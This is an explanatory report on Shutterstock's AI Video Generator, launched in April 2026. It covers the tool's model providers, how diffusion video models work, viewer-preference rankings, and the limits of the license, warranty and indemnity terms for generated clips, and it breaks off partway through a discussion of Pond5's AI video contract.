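# Shutterstock's AI Video Generator and the Licensing of AI-Made Video

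## What did Shutterstock launch in April 2026?

Shutterstock's AI Video Generator is an online tool that makes video clips from a written description or an image. Shutterstock, a New York company that licenses photographs, video and music, launched it on April 15, 2026. The tool uses video models from other companies, including Google and the AI start-up Runway. Shutterstock sells access to these models, lets customers bring in material from its collection, and offers the finished clips with a license for commercial use.

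### Stock libraries and video models

A stock library is a collection of ready-made images, video and music that customers license instead of commissioning their own. A bakery that wants ten seconds of rising dough for an advertisement could hire a camera crew, or it could find an existing clip in a library and license it within minutes. The person who shot the clip, called a contributor, normally keeps the copyright and earns a share of the license fees. The same clip may well appear in a competitor's advertisement.

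Most of these sales take place under a royalty-free license. The customer pays once and may then use the work repeatedly without owing further royalties, within the limits the license sets. A common limit forbids customers to resell the file by itself. Permission is a large part of what a business pays for, because an advertiser who copies a photograph off the web without it may face legal action from the photographer.

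A generative video model is a program trained on a large body of existing footage and pictures to generate new clips on request. In text-to-video, the user types an instruction, called a prompt, such as "dough rising in a steel bowl, morning light", and the model generates a matching clip. In image-to-video, the user supplies a still image, and the model generates a clip that starts from the image or uses it as a guide. For example, the bakery could upload a photograph of its loaf and ask for steam. The generated clip, with any sound, is the output, and the company that trains and runs the model is the model provider. Google and Runway are model providers, while Shutterstock, in this product, is the platform that sells access to their models.

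Jon Oringer founded Shutterstock in 2003 with thousands of his own digital photographs, and the company credits him with creating the first global marketplace to sell images by subscription. Shutterstock now trades on the New York Stock Exchange and owns other brands, including the footage marketplace Pond5 and the animated-image service GIPHY. It also sells AI developers the right to train models on its collection. Shutterstock had 890,000 subscribers, down from 1,060,000, according to secwatch.observer's *Shutterstock Q3 revenue falls 33% to $173.9M* (2026), a digest of the company's November filing. An undated customer story from Runway gives a much larger figure, "3.6M+ active subscribers", but doesn't explain who counts as one. A $3.7 billion merger with its rival Getty Images fell through in mid-2026 after a regulatory hurdle in Britain, according to Ray's *Getty Images Pulls Plug on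 $3.7 Billion Shutterstock Merger* (2026).

### The announcement of April 15

In its press release, Shutterstock (2026) described the generator as a single place to use text-to-video and image-to-video models "from Google, Runway, and more". To start a clip, customers could type a prompt, animate a still image, "evolve existing brand assets", or build on an item from the stock library. The company pitched the tool for every stage of a project, from trying out ideas to making the finished advertisement.

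Typing a prompt is text-to-video and animating a still is image-to-video, but it is less clear how the generator handles a brand asset. A product photograph is just another still, while last year's commercial requires a model that accepts video as input, and Shutterstock mentioned no such model. The same doubt applies to library items, which include video and music as well as pictures.

In the release, Paul Teall, Shutterstock's vice president of marketplace strategy, said that customers would get two free generations, meaning two requests to a model. That is enough to see the tool work but little more, since the same prompt can produce quite different clips on different runs. Shutterstock did not say whether the free clips come with a commercial license. It promised "multiple licensing options" without describing them. The phrase could refer to different permitted uses, prices or levels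 of legal protection.

In its release, Shutterstock relied most on the term "commercial-ready", which it defined by "high-quality standards and clear licensing". It supported neither claim. The release contains no test results, model comparisons or customer verdicts to show quality, and no license text or summary of what customers may do with a clip. Shutterstock also did not mention indemnity, a promise to defend customers against certain legal claims and pay the resulting costs, in April. It did so two months later, in a release about its wider platform.

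Shutterstock also did not say which models or versions the generator uses. It named two model providers and left "and more" unexplained. The version matters because providers often replace their models, and it largely determines how long a clip can run, how sharp it is and whether it has sound. Shutterstock gave no maximum clip length, and no price beyond the two free generations.

The press release ends by directing readers to a product page, where prices and technical limits would normally appear, so its gaps don't prove that Shutterstock was hiding anything. Still, they look large compared with what similar sellers publish. According to *What is the AI Video Generator?*, a help page from the rival stock library Storyblocks, a text prompt produces a clip of up to 8 seconds in a wide or upright format. The Storyblocks license is described there as covering outputs that start from text or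 from the company's own library. Users can also upload their own images, but the license statement doesn't mention outputs made from them. Shutterstock's customers, who are invited to start from their own brand assets, have reason to ask how its license treats uploads, since Storyblocks' terms apply only to Storyblocks.

The omission most likely to mislead readers is what data the generator's models were trained on. Below the announcement, Shutterstock included its standard paragraph about its data-licensing business, which advertises "rights-cleared" datasets with "clear data provenance". A hurried reader could conclude that the models were trained only on such data, but Shutterstock did not claim this. Runway licenses training data from Shutterstock but may have used other data too, and Shutterstock did not state in the April announcement what Google or the unnamed providers used.

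### Who else looked at it

Most of the coverage repeated the press release. TechIntelPro's *Shutterstock Launches AI Video Generator with Leading Models for Commercial Use* (2026) appeared the next day under the byline of PR Newswire, a service that companies pay to distribute their announcements. Martechvibe's *Shutterstock Launches AI Video Generator* repeated Teall's quotations and whole sentences around them. Agile Brand Guide's *Shutterstock Expands Commercial-Ready GenAI Solutions with AI Video Generator* even kept the company's headline. Someone searching for the product will find a handful of outlets that seem to agree, but all of them had the same source.

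The site Footage Secrets went further than Shutterstock did. It told readers not to worry about the "fine print" of AI rights and said that every generated video is "commercially ready and fully licensable". Shutterstock had referred to licensing options, which usually differ in what they allow, and a customer would have to read the fine print to find out how.

A web search finds no reviews in which someone ran a set of prompts through the generator and published the clips, and no news reports that explain the license terms. Almost the only evidence about how well the product works is what Shutterstock says about it. The company's statements are decent evidence that the tool exists and that Google and Runway are suppliers, since either could easily contradict the claim, but they are poor evidence that it meets "high-quality standards".

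### The steps that led to it

Teall introduced the video tool by saying that customers already trusted Shutterstock's AI image tools. According to the product staff Runway interviewed, Shutterstock began building generative AI into its platform in late 2022 and launched an image generator in January 2023. It marketed the image generator much as it would market the video tool three years later. Shutterstock presented it as a tool for "generating and licensing" visuals, included it in existing subscriptions, and called itself the first company to support AI generation that pays artists.

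Shutterstock's connection with Runway began in early 2024, when the two companies signed a multi-year agreement under which Runway licensed Shutterstock material to train its models. Shutterstock then added Runway's image generation to its own image generator as one of several engines. Runway is therefore both a customer of Shutterstock's data business and a supplier to its creative tools, so each company has a commercial reason to speak well of the other. This also applies to the interview, which Runway published as a customer story to attract more business.

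The interview is still the most informative account of the run-up to the launch. It is undated, but the staff mentioned features on their "roadmap for 2026", so it probably took place in 2025. At the time, Shutterstock was testing image-to-video with Runway and giving some customers early access. It planned to open the feature to everyone and then add text-to-video, and the April launch included both. The staff also said that customers wanted to know whether they could lengthen or edit a clip once they had it. They said such features were due in 2026, but Shutterstock announced neither in April.

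The staff also said that ideation and storyboarding (sketching a film shot by shot before making it) had become major uses of the existing tools, and that a growing share of the generated material was later licensed. They gave no figure for that share. If many customers generate clips only to show a colleague an idea, the commercial license matters less to them than the April publicity suggests.

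Pond5, the group's footage marketplace, also has a video generator. *Bring your imagination to life with VideoAI* describes a tool that uses Google's Veo 3 and Veo 3 Fast models to generate video from text, including dialogue, background sound and music. Customers buy credits in advance, with no subscription. Each generation costs 100 credits regardless of model, length or resolution, and credits expire after a year. Pond5 places no restrictions of its own on how customers use the output, but it makes them responsible for ensuring that the clip doesn't infringe anyone's rights. The page gives no launch date, so it is unclear exactly where VideoAI falls in the sequence.

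Pond5's VideoAI shows that a company in the same group can state its models, charging method and division of legal responsibility on one public page. But the April product's terms can't be inferred from VideoAI's, because Shutterstock's generator has more than one model provider and accepts images, and the April release doesn't link its terms to Pond5's.

The group had already sold AI video before April 2026. When Shutterstock (2025) reported its results on November 5, 2025, Paul Hennessy, then the chief executive, said that the company was improving its unlimited content products, which are subscriptions that allow unlimited downloads, by including generative models for images, video and audio. The April launch seems to have added only a video generator under the Shutterstock name, aimed at all of its customers, with models from several providers and access to the main library.

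On April 1, Shutterstock (2026) announced an app inside ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, that lets users find the library's images, videos, music and sound effects. The generator followed two weeks later and made other companies' AI available within Shutterstock's own product.

### Changes since the launch

On June 11 the company announced that its content library was evolving into a "human-led, AI-powered creative platform". Video generation became one function among many. The additions that Shutterstock (2026) listed, as far as they bear on generated video, were these:

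- Model Match, software that reads a prompt and picks the model for it, so that the customer need not choose.
- Content reference and first-frame reference, which let a customer guide an output with an existing asset.
- Prompt enhancement, which fills out a customer's written instruction.
- Indemnification for AI-generated content, with human review behind it.

Shutterstock also added AI editing of library items, staff who advise customers on creative work, and a search tool that takes conversational requests. It said contributors would continue to earn royalties when customers edit their works with AI and license them through the platform. It did not say the same about clips that a model generates from a prompt alone.

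As in the April release, Shutterstock named no model, gave no clip length and published no measure of quality in the June release. It described the new features as part of the platform in general, so it's hard to tell which of them work with video. First-frame reference almost certainly does, because still images don't have a first frame.

On July 23 the company opened two unlimited-download subscriptions to customers worldwide. Both include monthly AI generation credits and models from "OpenAI, Google, Runway and more" (Shutterstock, 2026). OpenAI was not in the April list, but its models may not be for video, because the subscriptions also cover image generation and Shutterstock did not say which providers' models are used for which task. It also did not say how many credits a subscriber gets or how many a video requires.

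Shutterstock's next product announcement came on August 12, when it launched a connector for Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, that lets users search the library and license existing works without leaving the conversation (Shutterstock, 2026). Shutterstock does not appear to have announced any change to the video generator since then.

The company has changed much more than the product. When it released its second-quarter results, Shutterstock (2026) cancelled the conference call scheduled for August 6 and declined to give a forecast for the rest of the year, because a "strategic update" was pending. On October 29, Shutterstock (2026) announced that Oringer, who had stepped down as chief executive in 2020 and stayed on as chairman, was returning to the job, with Hichame Assi as president and chief operating officer.

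## How does the generator make a video, and how good are its models?

Shutterstock's software prepares the customer's request, and another company's model makes the video. In press releases, Shutterstock has described some of what its software does. The best guide to the rest of the process is how Google and Runway supply their models to other businesses.

### From request to file

A request can start from a prompt, a picture or both, as Shutterstock documented in April. In June it added prompt enhancement "for richer queries". Someone who types "busy café, morning" has left out the camera, the light and the people, and the enhancement software presumably adds such details. Longer prompts suit a model like Google's Veo because Google trained it on detailed captions as well as short ones, which its Gemini models wrote, according to the *Veo 3 Tech Report*. Shutterstock did not say in its announcements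 whether customers can read the enhanced prompt. If they can't, they will struggle to tell whether the enhancement software or the video model added an unwanted detail.

Model Match, a feature Shutterstock documents, picks the model. Placing this step after the prompt rewrite is an inference, and the software could just as well pick a model first and then rewrite the prompt to suit it.

Next, Shutterstock has to pass the request to the model provider. The staff Runway interviewed described connecting to Runway through its API, an interface that lets one company's software send requests to another's. Google also supplies Veo through an API. Google DeepMind's *Veo 3.1 Lite* (2026), the fact sheet for a model released a week before Shutterstock's launch, lists API access for "downstream providers".

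Shutterstock hasn't published what it sends to Runway, but Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company that resells Runway's Gen-4.5 model to developers, documents how they request videos. A request names the model and contains a prompt of up to 1,000 characters. It can also include an image, a frame size such as 1280 by 720 pixels, a length in seconds, and a setting that controls how the service screens for public figures. When the clip is ready, the developer gets the status "Completed" and a web address for the video file. Shutterstock's exchange with Runway is probably similar, with the customer seeing only a progress indicator.

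The provider can also refuse a request or mark the result. Google runs filters on Veo's output and adds SynthID, an invisible watermark. Runway attaches C2PA metadata, a record of where a file came from. Shutterstock did not say in its announcements whether the files customers download still contain these marks.

The last step is to download the clip under a license. Shutterstock documents that it licenses the clips, but not which screens a customer goes through before the download. Its staff spoke of generated content and licensed content as different quantities, which suggests that customers generate a clip first and then decide whether to license it, but they said this before the video launch, when the image generator was the main product. The human review that Shutterstock announced in June must also happen near the end. Shutterstock did not say whether a person reviews every clip or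 only those for which a customer wants legal protection.

### How a video model works

An eight-second clip at 24 frames per second has 192 frames. At 1280 by 720 pixels, with three color values for each pixel, that is about 530 million numbers. A model that worked on all of them directly would be very slow, so Veo uses latent diffusion, which first reduces how many numbers the model has to process.

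An autoencoder, a pair of neural networks trained together, does the compression. One network turns a video into a much shorter list of numbers, called a latent representation, and the other turns the list back into a video. Veo's video latents cover both space and time, so a single entry can describe how a patch of the picture changes over several frames. Veo has a separate autoencoder for sound. Google doesn't disclose how much either one compresses its input.

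Runway has recently been more specific about one of its own systems, Praxis-1, which it released in November 2026 to control robots. Praxis-1 builds on what Runway calls its video foundation model. According to the technical post, reproduced in Releasebot's *Runway AI Updates & Release Notes* (2026), video is compressed in time, with six latent frames representing 24 frames of video. Runway did not say that this foundation model is Gen-4.5, so Praxis-1 is evidence of how Runway builds video models, but only indirect evidence of what Shutterstock's customers use.

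The model creates a clip in the compressed form by removing noise. During training, the developer takes the latent representation of a real clip, mixes in random numbers, and trains a network to undo the damage. In the version that Runway used for Praxis-1, called rectified flow, the mixture can be written as

z_t = (1 − t) · z + t · ε

where z is the real clip in compressed form, ε is random noise, and t runs from 0 (all clip) to 1 (all noise). The network sees z_t and learns to predict the direction v = ε − z, which leads from the clip to the noise. Going the other way leads back to the clip.

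For example, if one value in the clip is 0.8 and the noise is −0.4, the mixture halfway, at t = 0.5, is 0.2, and the correct direction is −1.2. Subtracting half of −1.2 from 0.2 gives back the original 0.8, so with a perfect prediction, one step would be enough. But a real generation starts from noise alone, and a huge number of clips could fit the prompt, so the network's early predictions are a blurry compromise among them. The software therefore takes a small step, runs the network again, and repeats. The broad layout tends to settle before the fine detail. At the end, the autoencoder's second half turns the finished latents into frames.

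Google says Veo uses the same loop, applying a transformer-based network repeatedly to random noise to produce the video. A transformer is a network in which every part of the input can influence every other part. Veo generates sound and picture together, which helps the sound of a door slamming match the moment it closes on screen. Google doesn't give the number of steps or the exact formula.

Each run normally starts from new random noise, so the same prompt can return different clips. Most diffusion models produce a whole clip at once. *Coherent, Interactive Worlds*, an article on Runway's GWM-1 models, explains that GWM-1 instead generates one frame after another so that a user can steer it in real time. Runway's post on Praxis-1 says that its base model, like most diffusion models, learned to generate whole clips, with every frame able to draw on every other, "including later ones".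 The model has learned that causes usually come before their effects, but nothing in this procedure enforces that order.

The prompt enters through a text encoder, a network that turns words into numbers the video network can use at each step. To strengthen the effect of the text, developers often use classifier-free guidance. The software makes two predictions, one with the prompt (v_text) and one without (v_none), and combines them:

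v = v_none + w · (v_text − v_none)

With w = 1, the result is the prediction with the prompt. A larger w exaggerates whatever the prompt changed. High values generally make a model follow the prompt more closely, but make its output somewhat less varied and its colors less natural. Runway uses this technique in Praxis-1, with a value of 4 on one robot arm. Google doesn't say in the Veo report whether it uses the technique.

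To start from a picture, the software also compresses the picture and adds it to the sequence without noise. The network then uses this clean frame as it removes noise from the others. Neither Google nor Runway explains how Veo 3 or Gen-4.5 does this, but Praxis-1 works in a similar way. It starts from noise and uses clean frames from the robot's cameras to predict the next 1.6 seconds.

Google and Runway both leave out a lot about their video models. In the Veo 3 report, Google gives no parameter count, dataset size or list of training sources. When Runway (2025) announced Gen-4.5, it credited better "pre-training data efficiency" and later training stages without describing either. Runway has published far more about Praxis-1, including the size of its video network (26.9 billion parameters, of which about 2.8 billion are active at a time). Anyone can download the model (Runway, *Praxis-1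 is now available*). Google discloses even less about its newer video model than about Veo. The *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card* (Google DeepMind, 2026) describes the architecture in one sentence, as a transformer that handles text, images, video and sound.

### Model Match and reference pictures

Shutterstock says Model Match is meant to use the model "best suited to the creative task". Some choices are easy, because a prompt with spoken dialogue needs a model that produces speech and a request with a picture needs one that accepts pictures. Choosing between two models that can both do the job is much harder, and Shutterstock did not say how its software decides. It could use past test results, customers' download rates, speed, cost or some mixture. Shutterstock also did not say whether a customer can see or overrule the choice.

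Google's own figures show that the better model can depend on whether the prompt includes an image. Google DeepMind compared Veo 3.1 Lite with Veo 3.1 Fast, and Lite won 54.6% of comparisons across 1,000 text prompts but only 47.2% across 646 prompts with images. If each prompt counted as one independent verdict, the text result is unlikely to be luck, but the image result could be. So a program that selects the model well could improve results a little, at least between these two. But if it sends the second shot of a campaign to a different model, the color and movement may no longer match the first.

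Shutterstock did not define its two reference features. The name "first-frame reference" makes it fairly clear that the picture becomes the opening frame. A content reference probably works more loosely, with the model keeping a subject or a look but composing a new picture around it. *Introducing Veo 3.1 and new creative capabilities in Flow* (Gallegos and Iljic, 2025) lists a similar pair, "Frames to Video" and "Ingredients to Video", among the existing features of Google's filmmaking tool Flow. The video maker Pictory also separates an image that controls the starting frame from images that guide the style, and its software rejects a request that includes both for one scene. It is unclear whether Shutterstock has the same restriction.

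The first frame sets a clip's opening composition. *First Frame Is the Place to Go for Video Content Customization* reports that video models also use it as a kind of memory, storing the objects in it and reusing them later in the clip. The paper demonstrates this on a version of Wan, Alibaba's video model, but not on Veo or Gen-4.5. If those models behave similarly, a cup that is sharp and fully visible in the starting photograph is more likely to look the same throughout the clip.

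Animating a library picture differs from training a model on the library. Training changes a model's parameters, the stored numbers that determine how it responds to every later request. When a customer animates a picture, the parameters stay the same, so the picture affects only that clip. A provider could keep the picture and train on it later, but that would be a separate act, and whether the provider may do so depends on its contract. The first-frame researchers did change a model when they trained it further on 20 to 50 examples. Runway also changes its models when it trains them on material licensed from Shutterstock.

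### A café photograph becomes an advertisement

An advertiser might start with a stock photograph of a café. A barista stands behind the counter with a milk jug, and a plain white cup stands in front. A handwritten menu hangs on the wall, and an empty street is visible through the window. The advertiser wants an eight-second video in which the camera moves slowly toward the counter while the barista pours milk and slides the cup forward.

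The advertiser selects the photograph as the first frame. Pictory advises describing the motion and leaving out what the picture already shows. The prompt might read: "One continuous shot. The camera moves slowly toward the counter. The barista pours milk into the cup and slides it forward. Steam rises, quiet morning street outside."

The picture has to fit the video frame before generation starts. Many photographs have a 3:2 aspect ratio, while wide video is 16:9, so filling the frame means cutting about 16% of the photograph's height. If the menu hangs near the top edge, the crop may remove a line of it.

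An eight-second clip at 24 frames per second has 192 frames. The photograph supplies one, and the model has to generate the other 191. The photograph doesn't show the inside of the cup, the far side of the jug, the barista's other hand or how the barista moves, so the model has to make these up, along with any sound. The camera movement affects how much the model has to add. Moving straight in mostly enlarges what the photograph already shows, but turning right would require it to generate the rest of the café.

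The cup is the most obvious place for an error. Runway warns that Gen-4.5 sometimes loses an object after something briefly covers it, and gives a vanishing cup as an example. Here, the barista's arm passes in front of the cup during the pour, so the cup may disappear or reappear with a handle it didn't have before. Runway also reports that effects can come before their causes, so the coffee could turn pale before the milk reaches it.

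Runway also lists a weakness that is easier to overlook, "success bias", which means that actions in Gen-4.5's clips succeed too often. For example, a badly aimed kick may still score. In the café, the milk would form a perfect pattern without a drop on the counter. An advertiser probably wants that in a mood shot, but it would be a problem in an advertisement for a jug that doesn't drip, because the clip would show a result that no real jug produced.

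The menu may come out worst. Google found Veo 3 "still poor at generating text", and it lists accurate text among the challenges for Gemini Omni Flash too. The letters are legible in the first frame, but as the camera approaches, the model has to redraw them larger in every frame, and they can easily turn into scribbles. It would be safer to choose a photograph with no text and add any words in editing software.

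Google noticed that Veo 3 favors cinematic footage with frequent cuts and dramatic angles, so it may not keep the scene to a single shot. Several of Runway's sample prompts for Gen-4.5 specify a continuous shot or no scene cuts, and that instruction seems worth including with either model. If people appear on the empty street, how they look will also depend on the model. Google generated 16 videos for each of 140 professions and found that Veo 3 appeared to favor lighter skin tones when a prompt didn't specify race.

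If the first clip fails, the customer can change the prompt and try again. Pond5 sensibly advises users of its own Veo tool to change one detail at a time. But unless the software reuses the same starting noise, other details can change too. The next run can fix the cup but spoil the barista's hand, so a good eight-second clip may take several attempts.

### What viewers prefer

The most common way to compare video models is a blind vote. Two models receive the same prompt or picture, and a viewer picks one of the two clips without seeing the models' names. The organizers turn many such votes into Elo ratings, which come from chess. Only the difference between two ratings matters. On the usual scale, a model that leads another by 12 points should win about 52% of their contests, and one that leads by 100 points should win about 64%.

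Runway's Gen-4.5 and Google's Veo 3 led these votes while Shutterstock was preparing its launch. On November 30, 2025, they ranked first and second in the text-to-video ranking of Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, according to The Decoder. Gen-4.5 led by 21 points, which means viewers should prefer it to Veo 3 in about 53 of 100 contests.

*xAI's Cost-Effective Video Generator* reports that xAI's Grok Imagine 1.0 overtook both Gen-4.5 and Veo 3.1 in Artificial Analysis' text-to-video and image-to-video rankings in early 2026. In a separate LM Arena vote, Veo 3.1 was still slightly ahead of Grok for text-to-video and slightly behind it for image-to-video.

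By late 2026 Veo and Runway's own models had dropped out of the top places. Arena's (2026) image-to-video ranking of December 1 covered 51 models and about 2.7 million votes. Google held first and fifth place with versions of Gemini Omni, not Veo, and models from Kling, MiniMax and ByteDance held second to fourth. Artificial Analysis' *Image to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)* was similar in August, with ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 first.

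| Date | Ranking | Highest-rated model | Best result for Veo or Runway's own models |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 30, 2025 | Artificial Analysis, text-to-video (The Decoder) | Gen-4.5: 1,247 | Gen-4.5: 1,247; Veo 3: 1,226 |
| Early 2026 | LM Arena, image-to-video (*xAI's Cost-Effective Video Generator*) | Grok Imagine: 1,400 | Veo 3.1: 1,395 |
| August 2026 | Artificial Analysis, image-to-video with sound | Seedance 2.0: 1,191 | Not in the top six |
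| December 1, 2026 | Arena, image-to-video | Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash: 1,510 | Not in the top eight |

Ratings in different rows can't be compared, because each ranking has its own scale, voters and set of models. Small gaps within a ranking also mean little. In August, the top three models at Artificial Analysis were rated 1,191, 1,184 and 1,182, based on 6,483 to 15,007 samples each. The margins of error were 7 to 9 points, so the order of the three could easily be chance. The next model, rated 1,111, was clearly behind.

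The votes also come from different people. According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Video-I2V v1.1*, the ratings for clips with sound use only evaluators vetted by the firm, while those for clips without sound also include public votes from before 2026. In both cases, voters choose the clip they prefer from those made from the same picture. They don't have to check whether it would work in an advertisement, so in the café example, a beautiful clip with the wrong cup might beat a duller one with the right cup.

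The rankings are hard to apply to Shutterstock because the company did not name the model versions it uses. In September 2026, Runway's *Our Research* still presented Gen-4.5 as "the world's best video model", although newer models had passed it in the votes. Google is replacing Veo with Gemini Omni in its Gemini app. Google's *Gemini Omni Flash* documents the version for developers, which makes clips of 3 to 10 seconds at up to 4K resolution. Shutterstock's customers have one of the highest-rated models available if the company has switched to Omni, or a good model from 2025 if it still uses Veo 3.1.

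### Realism, physics and following instructions

Runway has also tested whether people can recognize its clips as artificial. For *The Turing Reel*, published in January 2026, it took the first frames of real videos from Filmpac, a footage library, and had Gen-4.5 continue each one, much as a Shutterstock customer would do with a library item. Runway generated each clip once, without picking the best of several attempts, and trimmed the real and generated versions to five seconds. 1,043 people each watched ten real and ten generated clips and judged which were which.

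Participants were right 57.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Only 99 people, or 9.5%, got at least 15 of the 20 right, the score Runway required for a reliable detector. Runway concluded that over 90% of participants could not reliably tell the difference.

The clips were evidently convincing, but the conclusion is a little too strong. Of the 1,043 people, 99 reached 15 correct answers, well above the 22 or so expected from guessing. With only 20 clips, a person who answers correctly 65% of the time would reach 15 only about one time in four, so many participants may have had some ability that the test was too short to confirm. Runway designed and ran the study itself and selected the source videos.

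The results by subject are more useful to an advertiser. People were right 58% to 65% of the time on faces, hands and human actions, but only 45% to 47% on animals and architecture. In the café clip, viewers would probably accept the walls and furniture as real, and would be more likely to notice something wrong with the barista. A mistake is also more likely in eight seconds of video than in five.

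A realistic clip may still not follow the prompt, and the main evidence on prompt-following comes from Google. Google's *Veo 3 Model Card* (2025) describes how human raters compared Veo 3 with rival models on 1,003 text prompts that Meta had published for this purpose. For image-to-video, Google used 355 image-text pairs from the benchmark VBench and included Runway's Gen-4 among the competitors. Google reports that Veo 3 came first for overall preference and for following prompts. Using Meta's prompts made it harder to choose flattering examples, but Google still ran the comparison itself. The card dates from May 2025, so it doesn't cover Gen-4.5 or any model from 2026.

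There is less evidence on physics. Runway claimed "unprecedented physical accuracy" for Gen-4.5, and Google wrote that Veo 3 can convincingly simulate real-world physics, but neither company gave a physics score. Runway illustrated its claim with clips it had chosen, such as one in which a balloon person bursts when a cactus person hugs them. One could measure physical accuracy by, for example, filming real pours, giving a model the first frame of each, and checking whether the liquid rises as it did in the real cup. A preference vote doesn't measure this, since many viewers won't notice a liquid that rises too fast.

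The providers' lists of weaknesses are more credible than their praise, because a company has little reason to invent faults in its own product. They largely agree that consistency is a problem. Google says complete consistency in complex scenes and motion remains a challenge for Veo 3, and Google DeepMind said the same about complex motion for Gemini Omni Flash a year later. Runway calls its three listed failures "common to video generation models". Newer models have done better in the votes, but their makers have not said these problems are solved.

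### Tests of Shutterstock's own tool

No published test of Shutterstock's generator was found, and the rankings above cover models supplied directly by their makers. Runway's customer story reports 350,000 "assets generated with Runway", but this measures use, not quality. At the time, Runway's models mainly produced still images for Shutterstock's customers.

A model's rating may not apply to a product that adds its own steps. Prompt enhancement could improve a vague request but add unwanted detail to a precise one. For a difficult shot such as a pour, Model Match could pick either the better model or the weaker one. A fair test would run the same café photographs and prompts through Shutterstock and directly through Google and Runway, without selecting the best clips. Raters who don't know which service made each clip could then check the cup, the menu and the pour, and the testers could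 count how many attempts each service needed for a usable shot.

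## What does the license protect a customer against?

A seller who calls a clip "licensable" may be offering up to three things: permission to use the clip, a warranty, and an indemnity. A customer can easily get permission without the other two. A warranty is the seller's assurance that something about the clip is true, usually that it infringes nobody's rights. An indemnity commits the seller to defend the customer if someone outside the contract makes a claim.

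Suppose a coffee roaster advertises with a generated clip of a café, and a painter recognizes her mural on the wall. The platform's permission is no defense against the painter, because she never agreed to the use of her mural. If the platform gave a warranty, the roaster can argue that the platform broke its contract, but the roaster has to deal with the painter first and then try to recover its loss. If the platform gave an indemnity, it takes on the dispute and pays, usually up to a maximum called the liability cap.

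### What Shutterstock has promised

Searches turn up no current Shutterstock terms for AI-generated video. Customers presumably accept some terms when they license a clip, but the company's announcements and financial filings don't describe them.

In its June release, Shutterstock offered "indemnification backed by human review for AI-generated content". The same list of features includes both image and video generation, so the indemnity appears to cover video, but Shutterstock did not confirm this. It also did not say which plans include the indemnity, how much the indemnity pays or what it excludes.

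Shutterstock's *Form 10-Q* (2026), its report to the US securities regulator for the quarter ending June 30, adds a small doubt about whether the indemnity includes video. The entry for generative AI content lists only images, although the video generator had been on sale for more than two months. The company may have reused an old description.

The June wording resembles an offer from July 2023, when Shutterstock (2023) announced "full indemnification" for AI images to its enterprise customers, meaning larger businesses. The offer covered only images generated and licensed on its site. Customers had to request the indemnity, and a person then reviewed the image. They could then license the image under the protections in their existing agreement. "Full" therefore seems to have meant the cover they already had for ordinary stock, which could be quite small for a customer with a low cap.

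Shutterstock had first tried indemnifying generated images in individual cases. In May 2023 it indemnified a technology company's use of a generated image for an online developer conference, and shortly afterwards it did the same with images for a cable network's upcoming television series. In both cases Shutterstock knew how the customer planned to use the images, which makes a review much more useful. For example, a picture of a smiling woman may be harmless in a travel brochure but a problem in an advertisement for a medical treatment.

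The reviews took a day or two on average, and an "express review" was also available, according to Digiday's *By adding human review of AI content, Shutterstock expands indemnity*, which draws on an interview with Jeff Cunning, then Shutterstock's vice president of product. That wait is reasonable for the main picture of a campaign. It would be awkward for a team that generates forty versions of a video in an afternoon, unless it submits only the two or three it wants to publish.

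A reviewer can spot a logo, a celebrity's face or a famous cartoon character, but nobody can compare a clip with every photograph, film and song it might resemble. A close copy of a little-known photographer's work would probably get through. The customer still needs the indemnity because the review can't remove all the risk. Shutterstock therefore overstated the protection in its 2023 announcement, which said that the review would ensure that AI content created no additional risk for the customer.

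The 2023 offer was also based on the training data. Shutterstock argued that it could indemnify images because of its relationship with artists, and that its image generator had learned from ethically sourced works. Shutterstock's 2024 FAQ, *Make stock your own with creative AI*, limited the guarantee of commercial safety to images from Shutterstock's own AI, because the company had trained it on "proprietary data". Shutterstock can't easily make the same argument for a video generator that uses models from Google and other companies, since it hasn't said what those companies trained them on. In the June release, it cited only human review.

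### The terms for ordinary stock video

Shutterstock may apply its ordinary licenses to generated clips, as it did with generated images. According to the 2024 FAQ, customers could download an AI image under either a Standard or Enhanced License. *Content Policy Updates*, a Shutterstock help page for contributors, also refers to "protections and coverage issued under Shutterstock licenses" for users of the image tool. The "multiple licensing options" in the April announcement could therefore be the same two licenses, although Shutterstock has not confirmed this.

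According to a copy of Shutterstock's *Terms of Service* stored in April 2024, the Standard license would let a customer use a video on websites, social media and apps for an audience of up to 500,000, but not on television, on streaming services or in cinemas. The Enhanced license would add those outlets and remove the audience limit.

The Enhanced license permits more uses of a video, but Shutterstock's liability cap is $10,000 under both licenses. A company that pays more to show a clip on national television therefore gets no more protection than a blogger, although its larger audience makes it more likely that someone will recognize the work and sue. For images, the Enhanced license raises the cap from $10,000 to $250,000.

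Shutterstock warrants that a video in its "original unaltered form" will not infringe copyrights or trademarks or violate anyone's privacy or right of publicity, which is a person's right to control the commercial use of their name and likeness. It indemnifies the customer only when it has broken one of its warranties. It gives no warranty for the audio in a video, so it won't indemnify claims about the audio. If the customer licenses a music track separately, coverage is capped at the fee for that track.

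The license allows customers to modify a video, and nearly all of them do. But Shutterstock doesn't accept liability for losses caused by the modification or by the context in which the video appears. An editor who trims a stock clip and puts a slogan over it may therefore lose part of the protection, even though the license allows both changes.

The customer must also notify Shutterstock within five business days of when it learned, or should have learned, of a claim. It has to send both an email and a paper copy by certified mail or courier. Shutterstock does not pay legal fees that the customer ran up before the company had a reasonable chance to assess the claim. An advertiser who hires a lawyer first and notifies Shutterstock two weeks later could have no cover.

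These terms are more than two years old, but the main points still seemed to apply in mid-2026. In its June quarterly report, Shutterstock described a standard limit of $10,000 and the same exclusions for modifications and context. It described the limit as a total for all of a customer's claims, whereas the 2024 terms set a separate limit for each license type. The report's summary doesn't cover sound or the five-day notice, so those details could have changed.

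The first warranty in Shutterstock's old terms is that its contributors have given it all the rights it needs. This doesn't fit generated clips, because no one filmed them and promised Shutterstock that they had the right to license the footage. Shutterstock explains in its help page for contributors that it rejects AI-made submissions partly because contributors must prove that they own what they submit, which it considers impossible for AI output. Any warranty for clips from its own generator has to rest on something else, such as review, insurance or a promise from the model provider.

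### Pond5's contract for AI video

Pond5 has published a full contract for its own AI video tool (Pond5, 2026). It last updated the contract on February 24, seven weeks before Shutterstock launched its generator. This is the closest published substitute for a contract covering Shutterstock's generator, because it covers AI video and comes from the same group. Shutterstock's own terms may be more or less generous.

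Pond5's permission gives the customer little protection. Pond5 has no contributor's rights to pass on, so it only states that it claims no ownership of generated clips and sets no limits on how the customer uses them. This means Pond5 won't object to the customer's use, but no one else has agreed to it.

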